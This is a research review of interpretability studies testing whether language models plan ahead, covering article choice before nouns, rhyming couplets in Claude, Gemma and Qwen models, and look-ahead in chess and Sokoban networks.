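Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of sentence. The first set contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which describe a noun that takes "an". Each prompt begins with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to encourage the model to write an article next. The second set uses subtraction. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1", while any answer other than 1 takes "are". The third set is in Spanish. The description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should be followed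 by the masculine "el pulpo" (the octopus), while other descriptions should be followed by the feminine "la".

A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the first set, so the researchers measured recall for each form separately, meaning how often a model chose the form when the sentence needed it. For "a", every model exceeded 80%. For "an", the two smallest models scored zero because they always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and the 14B model exceeded 80%. For "is", the smallest models mostly failed and the 4B model scored just below chance, but the 8B and 14B models made no mistakes. Recall for "la" improved with model size but never passed 60%.

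The small models can work out the number, but they fail on "is" because they don't use the number to choose the verb. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. The small models still did so when given the wrong verb, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model, however, often changed the number to agree with the wrong verb, for example by writing "1" after "is".

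Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also affected the results. Models without it were slightly better at "an" from 1.7B upwards, but only instruction-tuned models reached high recall on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction tuning gives more practice with arithmetic.

### From "accountant" to "an"

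In the 14B model's circuit for the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". To test this link across the whole set, the researchers identified the noun's features as those that were active at the word "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had it in five of the ten texts that activated them most. These features seem to represent the noun wherever it comes up, not only when the model is about to write it.

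Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising the noun's features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to random features active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help.

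Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they already have a link from the noun to the article. Their mistakes seem to come at least partly from an earlier step, since these models had far fewer active noun features in the "an" sentences they got wrong than in those they got right. The two smallest models rarely had any active, and the 14B model had many whether or not it got the sentence right.

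The subtraction task gave similar results, with features for "1" activating features that promote "is". The Spanish interventions had little effect because the models had few features for the planned noun, and many of those responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect this is because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

Chinese, which these models handle well, offers another test. It places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and different nouns take different measure words. Using ten sentences, the researchers weakened the features of one sentence's noun and added the features of another sentence's noun. The models then produced the second noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases, and the method generally worked better in larger models.

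### Why only the rarer article responds

Neither zeroing nor boosting had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and a model can favour it without information about the noun.

Suppose that when the model has no noun planned, the logit of "a" is 2 higher than the logit of "an". Considering only these two words, "a" has a probability of 88% and "an" has 12%. If the features for "accountant" raise the logit of "an" by 4, the probability of "an" rises to 88%, and deleting those features returns it to 12%. If the features for "bookkeeper" raise the logit of "a" by 1, the probability of "a" rises only from 88% to 95%, so deleting them still leaves "a" much more likely than "an".

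A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning. Similarly, in the circuits, more of the influence on a model's output passed through the noun's features when it correctly chose "an" than when it chose the wrong article. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Even for "an", these features carried only a small share of the total influence, probably because much of the circuit detects that an article should come next and promotes both "a" and "an".

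### Holding the other features still

The boosting result could have a simpler explanation. Boosting a feature for "accountant" adds a direction to the activation, and that direction might happen to resemble the one that makes the model output "an". Boosting would then raise the logit of "an" directly, without the model working out which article the noun needs.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun's features while freezing all other features at their original values. The change could still affect the output directly, but it could no longer activate the features that promote "an". Zeroing the noun's features now did less harm, and boosting them made the correct article less likely about as often as it made it more likely. The noun therefore influences the article largely through other features, and its direct effect on the output can't explain the original result.

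A second experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers boosted the same noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, which suggests that the features do not promote "an" wherever they are active. The result also shows that activating a noun's features does not guarantee that a model prepares the words before it.

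In Chinese, freezing the other features only halved the effect. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun may promote the measure word directly. Those cases are weaker evidence of planning than the choice of "an" before "accountant", because the meaning of "accountant" is unrelated to its first sound.

### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

The freezing control does not rule out another possibility, that a model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase of several tokens, as it might store "New York". It would then write "an" because the phrase begins with it, without choosing the article to suit the noun.

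Hanna and Ameisen reply that their models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. This helps their case, but only one number in the task takes "is", so a model could have learned "there is 1" as a common phrase, whatever animal follows. They also found that when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun 30 to 40% of the time, which is a further reason to doubt that the noun and article are inseparable.

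A stronger reply comes from words that no model could have stored with an article. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with one to three billion parameters. They first examined token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In each model, a single direction separates words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound. They fitted this direction to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

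They then invented 500 tokens by sampling vectors that resembled those of real words. They placed each token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the model continue the English translation after "I saw". Changing only the vector's component along the sound direction switched most of the articles from "a" to "an". The preference for "an" at one end of this direction was weaker than the preference for "a" at the other, as with GPT-2 and Qwen-3.

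These models can't have memorised an article for a token that did not exist during training, so they must have a general way of matching the article to the sound of the next word. However, this test is easier than the accountant test because the invented word is already in the prompt. The model has to recognise that it will write this word next, but it doesn't have to find a noun that fits a description.

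Kim and Lee also tested sentences from Wikipedia, adapting the linear maps from *Future Lens* to predict the word after an article from the activation just before the article. In the late layers, the correct word was among the maps' top five predictions about 90% of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 82%, compared with 45% when they replaced the article with a random word from the sentence. These figures cover only places where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct.

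Next, they used the maps in reverse to find the direction at that earlier position that corresponds to the sound of the coming word. Shifting the activation along this direction switched 84 to 90% of articles in the small models at the best layers, and 86% in the 70B model. The same method switched 75% of articles in French, where "le" and "la" become "l'" before a vowel, and 66% in Italian.

The steering direction behind these high rates could partly represent the article itself instead of the coming noun. Steering worked only in late layers, where the article may already be determined, and an activation that is about to produce "an" also predicts that a vowel sound will follow. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their maps do not identify the exact computation. The experiment with invented words avoids this problem because it changes the word and keeps the rest of the model the same.

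### Changing the answer before the article

Maar and colleagues used steering to test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and steered in both directions, which made 20 ordered pairs. For each noun, they wrote 13 questions that suggested it as the answer and averaged the model's activations over them. They subtracted one noun's average from the other's to get a steering vector, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the activations at one layer and one position near the end of a new question.

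They tried the question mark, the last word before it and the line break after it, and kept the combination of layer and position that worked best. The best position was usually the last word. The question mark worked best mainly for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, which either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

The steering changed the articles as well as the answers. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a" made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent, and steering in the other direction had the opposite effect. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than questions that suggested that other noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models.

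The change in articles is evidence of backward planning, but it doesn't show that the model had chosen the answer by the end of the question. The steering vector comes from the difference between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, so it may change how the model represents the topic of the question. The model might then not work out "heart" until it is about to write the article. That would still be backward planning, because the noun would determine the article, but the plan would form later than the steering position suggests. The same doubt applies to the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, since most models kept relying on the rhyming word in the prompt.

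A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changes the planned answer or only the grammar. They gave Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by an answer that began "Now there". Half the questions had the answer 1 and half had the answer 3. Steering at the question mark had uneven effects:

| Original answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
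|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

On the question about the keys, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers only added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb did not cause the change of number. In this case, steering seems to have changed a representation of the answer that affects both words.

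The evidence is thin, however. Each answer had only ten test questions, so a success rate of 93% on one question and zero on the rest would average 9.3%. This question may therefore account for nearly all the changes from "are" to "is". In the tests from "is" to "are", the verb changed about half the time but the number never did, which looks more like steering the grammar than changing a planned answer.

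### Reliable at 14 billion parameters, detectable at one billion

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeed consistently on these tasks, while Maar and colleagues report planning in models with one billion. The two studies set different standards:

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Whether the model chooses the correct article unaided | Whether steering changes how often it writes each article |
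| Evidence of planning | High recall of the rarer form, and noun features that affect it | A shift towards the new noun's article |
| Models | Qwen-3 | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen-3 |
| Nouns | Hundreds of professions and objects | 20 common nouns |
| Examples in the prompt | One, usually with "a" | Two, one with each article |

If steering raised the share of answers containing "an" from 5% to 15%, Maar and colleagues would count this as a sign of backward planning. The same model could still write "a" before most nouns that need "an", and it would then fail Hanna and Ameisen's test.

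Maar and colleagues also used easier questions, keeping only those that at least two of three models with four to eight billion parameters answered correctly. A small model is therefore more likely to have the right noun available when it chooses the article. The prompt also includes both "an airplane" and "a bicycle", which should make the model less likely to default to "a".

The findings are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen found working links from nouns to articles in the 4B and 8B models, and Maar and colleagues found weaker effects in smaller models. Kim and Lee's small models could match an article to an upcoming word when that word was in the prompt or easy to predict. The 14 billion figure applies only to Qwen-3 and the choice of "an", as the 8B model chose "is" without error.

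## Do models work back from a rhyme?

An article comes just before its noun, so a model that writes "an" because of "accountant" is planning only two tokens ahead. Rhyming couplets test whether models plan over longer spans. The second line should rhyme with the first, and the model has to write several words before the rhyme. It could improvise, ignoring the rhyme until the last word and then picking one that fits, or it could plan backward, choosing the earlier words to lead up to the ending.

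### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first detailed experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one ensuring that the last word rhymed and the other that it made sense.

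They traced the circuit with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Working back from "rabbit", they found important parts of the circuit at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it", active at the end of the first line, fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit" as the next word.

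The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, but this affected the ending only when they did it at the line break.

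The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is especially informative because both words rhyme with "grab it", so the candidate ending changed but the required sound did not. Yet the middle of the line changed too, from a comparison ("like a starving") to a plain statement ("a powerful"). A second circuit, traced back from the word "like", helps to explain why. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". The same representation therefore influenced both the ending and the words leading up to it, which is backward planning.

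That detailed evidence comes from a single couplet. In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure covers only the endings, and while some of the new lines build up to the last word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", others don't, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

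Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, from "rabbit" to "mouse" on the same couplet by editing a description of its activation at the line break. One of the resulting lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The words before "mouse" would fit "rabbit" equally well, so this line isn't evidence that the ending shaped them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. In Haiku 3.5, doing this at the layer where the earlier work had located the planned words consistently produced "mouse", which supports the original finding. It had no effect in Opus 4.6, so it is less clear where that model keeps its plan. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost when the activation is rebuilt.

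### Changing the rhyme that the first line sets

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku, so they used open models. Most of these researchers changed the rhyme set by the first line, not the word the model had planned. Suppose a first line ends in "brick" and the model ends the second line in "trick". If a researcher makes the activation at "brick" more like the activation at "pain", the model may end the line in "rain" instead. But this could happen even if the model had planned nothing, because it could retrieve the altered rhyme from the first line when it reached the last word.

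An edit like this changes the constraint, much as rewriting the first line would. To show that a model has planned a particular word, a researcher needs to keep the constraint and change the word, as in the switch from "rabbit" to "habit". Changing the constraint can still reveal backward planning, but only if the researcher also checks whether the middle of the line adapts to the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues checked this in the same 23 models they had tested on articles. They chose ten rhyme families, or sets of words that rhyme, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors, as they had done for the nouns, and kept 20 for testing. They added each vector at either the last word of the first line or the line break, and sampled the second line 50 times per prompt.

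Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The exceptions, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B, were already poor at rhyming. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally rhymed more reliably.

### Finishing the line without the first line

Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to check whether the middle of a line suited its rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, so the prompt no longer set a rhyme. The model then completed fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If it had written the original line without planning for its rhyme, this fragment should be no more likely to lead to a word that rhymes with "brick" than a fragment from an unrelated couplet.

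In all 23 models, the fragments led back to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Fragments written under steering led to the new family about as often as ordinary fragments led to the original one. The models had therefore adapted the middle of the line to the new rhyme.

The test included every second line that a model wrote, whether or not it rhymed. A line that happens to suit a rhyme is more likely to end in one, so keeping only the couplets that rhymed might have selected lines that suited the rhyme by luck.

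Subject matter is harder to rule out. First lines that end in "king" or "ring" may be about royalty or weddings more often than other lines. If the second line stays on the subject, the subject alone could make "king" or "ring" a likely ending. A steering vector averaged over many such lines may encode some of the subject. The test also doesn't show how early in the line the model begins to prepare for the rhyme, since the last word or two of a fragment could provide most of the clues.

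One example suggests that a model can start preparing for a rhyme early in the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word onward.

### Two heads that look up the rhyme

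In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of this effect to two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line.

One such point comes after "And stood for years, enduring". The model's most likely continuation is normally "every trick", but when the model is steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it is "sun and rain". The researchers turned steering off and gave only these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. This produced 89% of steering's effect on the difference between the logits of "every" and "sun". Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then converted the information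 from the heads into predictions of specific words.

If the model chooses between "every" and "sun" to suit the coming rhyme, that choice is backward planning. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model had already chosen "rain". It may have represented "rain" and worked back to "sun and". Or it may have learned that "sun" continues a line well when the line needs to rhyme with "pain", without representing a specific ending. In either case, the heads can fetch the rhyme while the model is writing, so it doesn't need to store a finished plan at the line break.

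### A new rhyme without a better-suited line

Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of backward planning in Qwen-3, one of the model families Maar and colleagues had tested. Qwen-3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters wrote the second lines. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% when the researchers also counted words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

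They then traced circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the second line usually began with little sign of planning. For example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that indicate the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which activated features for the sound "-ayed" in the second line and eventually led to "laid".

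To test whether the rhyme also shaped the second line, Hanna and Ameisen steered the models at the end of the first. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The effect was considerable, since the models often failed to rhyme without steering, and the researchers count it as forward planning.

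Steering also changed the middle of the line. To see whether the new middle suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and asked the model to finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines. When they turned steering off, the model ended the altered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. The new words had done little to prepare for the new ending, although the results for the 8B and 14B models gave slight evidence of backward planning.

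The two tests differ in how easily they can detect a small effect, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the regeneration results. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the fragment was the only clue to the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which gave the model another clue. If, for example, an altered fragment raised the chance of a word that rhymes with "pain" from 2% to 8% when there was no other clue, the regeneration test could detect the increase. But if steering already raised the chance to about 40% with either fragment, the altered one might add too little to notice. Both results could therefore be correct if Qwen-3 prepares for rhymes only weakly.

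The studies also made different edits. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their rules identified as representing sounds, and the rules missed many relevant ones. Maar and colleagues used vectors that contained every average difference between two rhyme families, which could include differences in subject matter as well as sound.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before they wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also used features like these to steer the models as the models continued 100 children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, though the result depended on the steering strength. This is evidence that a model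 can work back from a word within a phrase, but not over a whole line.

### From the last word to the line break

Ma and Rui studied where models hold the rhyme. As a control, they first tested whether probes can predict a word eight tokens ahead in general text. They recorded activations while models continued 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large text collection. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

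In couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on general text predicted tokens at that distance. They also did better than probes at positions within the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between the line break and the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clear in the largest models but not in those with 8B parameters or fewer.

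The control shows that couplets differ from ordinary text, but not that the model has prepared an ending. Ordinary text seldom contains a word like "fright" that determines the sound of a word eight tokens later. The line break would therefore do much better than the control even if the model had only copied that sound to it.

To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and ended in "fear" in the other. Both prompts also included the start of the second line, "and hoped that". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and counted how often the model rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

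The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the line break succeeded in more than 7% of cases in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. Each success rate comes from 100 completions, but only five pairs of prompts.

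Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers of this 62-layer model, changing the activation at the last word changed the rhyme, but changing it at the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30. Patching at the line break had the most effect at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of cases. By then, patching at the last word had lost most of its effect.

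Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. Before layer 30, most of the rhyme information has not yet reached the line break, so changing the last word can still affect what arrives there. After the transfer, changing the last word no longer affects the rhyme, but changing the copy at the line break still does. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such shift and relied on the last word in every layer. Steering with average differences between rhyme schemes reproduced these patterns in all three models.

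The researchers traced the transfer to attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by the strength of this attention. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

Ma and Rui isolated the path through these heads in a stricter experiment. They first changed only the activation at the last word and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a run of the original prompt, which changed the rhyme in 57% of cases. This was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads, or of MLPs at the line break, had no effect.

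These results show that Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it later. They don't show that the rhyme shapes the words in between, because Ma and Rui counted only the endings. The model might store just the sound of "fear" at the line break, without a specific word such as "appear".

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In both models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. They suggest that some information bypasses the line break, since later positions can attend directly to the last word.

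These two Gemma models are the closest open counterparts to Haiku, and size alone doesn't explain why. Gemma2 9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, in which patching at the line break never worked, and Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either. Ma and Rui leave open whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training.

### The line break in small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that both promoted a later word and, when subtracted, changed the words leading up to that word. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, where cues about sound and compulsion seemed to combine to select the rhyme.

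Another attempt to reproduce the Haiku result shows why the position of an intervention matters. In April, Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B also worked at only one position. According to a July correction, that position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word, and not the line break. Steering there can succeed just by making the model output the injected word, so it is not evidence of planning.

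*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) tested the line break more directly in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, steering at the line break did not affect that word in any of them. For three of the models, Jacopin also ended prompts at the line break after the third line of a four-line poem, so the model had to write the whole final line. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around".

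The steering changed the next word but not the rhyme. Of 720 lines, 703 began with "around". A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but still rhymes with "about". In the three models that wrote whole lines, steering at the line break never reliably changed the rhyme.

The counting method could have hidden this. In the experiment with "around", the number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it, but some of those lines ended in "around" itself. Excluding them, the increase was from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. Jacopin also counted only lines that did not contain "around" at all, and found 17 with the new rhyme when the model was not steered and none when it was. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines did not contain "around".

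The choice of features could also explain the failure. Jacopin selected features that directly promote a word as the next output, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found theirs by tracing a circuit back from the finished rhyme. Jacopin's search may have missed features that a plan depends on.

Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B that didn't depend on choosing features. It replaced the whole activation at the line break with one from a poem that was identical except for the rhyming word at the end of its third line. With the activation replaced at every layer, the model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could also be due to chance, but the experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of about 1.4%. The two activations did differ, so the line break held some information about the preceding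 word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

These results agree with what Ma and Rui found at the line break in the smaller Gemma-3 models, but they don't show that small models ignore the rhyme until the last word. A model could attend to the end of the preceding line as it writes and adjust its words to suit the rhyme, without using the copy at the line break.

### Why the studies disagree

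The experiments changed different things in different places, and only some of them examined the words before the rhyme:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the ending follow? | Did the middle suit the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for specific words at the line break | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in individual examples |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | A description of the activation at the line break | About half the time | Not measured |
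| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | The rhyme family at the last word or line break | Yes, at the last word in all models | Yes, in the regeneration test |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for sounds at the end of the first line | About 40% of the time in the larger models | No clear improvement |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole activations at the last word or line break | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
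| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features or whole activations at the line break | No | The ending did not change |

Where a change is made explains the largest apparent conflict between the studies. Maar and colleagues report planning in every model because they could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui found that the line break had a causal role in only one model, but most of their other models also responded to changes at the last word. The models therefore differ mainly in where they store the rhyme, and finding no effect at the line break is weak evidence against planning elsewhere.

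Differences in steering strength make some comparisons between models less certain. Jacopin repeated the steering method of Maar and colleagues on three models and found that the steering vectors ranged in length from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying them all by 1.5, as Maar and colleagues did, may therefore disturb some models much more than others. A model that seems harder to steer may have received a smaller change relative to its usual activations.

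The experiments also support different claims about what the model represents. The regeneration test suggests that many models adapt a line to the sound it should end on. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" supports the stronger claim that Haiku had planned a specific word, because the required sound stayed the same. In the open-model experiments in the table, the researchers changed the sound itself, so a model could have followed the new rhyme without choosing a word in advance.

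## Do models work back from goals further away than the end of a line?

In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. More distant goals are harder to test in ordinary prose, because a story can reach the same ending in many ways. Chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban have exact rules and clear goals. In these games, researchers have found networks that choose a move because of what it makes possible several moves later. The closest parallel in language models is reasoning that a model writes to fit an answer it already has. Researchers have traced one such case step by step, but the evidence about longer reasoning is less direct.

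### A chess move that depends on a later one

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. They examined the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and has no causal mask, so attention can carry information between any two squares.

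In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, which is the third move counting both players' turns. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these.

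For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by removing a piece, and patched activations from it into the original position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination were also expected to matter. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

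One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting a single entry in its attention pattern to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination. In the example, this should hide the fact that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The change reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

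The expected rook move therefore changes the current knight move, which makes this explicit planning. Leela doesn't need to store anything for later, because it receives each new position as a separate input and computes the next move from scratch.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes became less accurate with distance, but even for the seventh move they did better than probes on a network with random weights. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. Cruz also found signs that the network computes more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one good line often made the network switch to another.

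The network sometimes finds the right line but doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and found 8,648 puzzles that Leela solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its output. Patching, ablation and probing gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones Leela got right, so the look-ahead was still working. The late layers shifted towards safer moves, and 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered against this shift, Leela solved 71.7% of them.

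The steering may have done more than uncover solutions the network had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before steering, perhaps because puzzles tend to reward aggressive play. The tests on the original network still show that a representation of a future move can affect the output without determining it.

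### Routes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Unlike Leela, the network carries activations from one move to the next, so it can store a plan.

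The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they examined, the network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

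To test whether the network follows these routes, they built levels with a short and a long way to succeed. It normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for the first step of the long route to the appropriate square. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the longer route:

| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
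|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the network might simply have avoided the marked squares. But in their examples, the decoded plan also changed to the longer route, including at squares they hadn't edited.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a network of the same design stores future moves in particular channels, which are grids of activations with one number for each square. They erased what 59 of these channels had kept from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current board. This lowered the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. The network therefore relies on a stored plan and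 doesn't just work out a new one at every step.

They also identified the weights that build the plan. Some extend a route one square at a time from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form.

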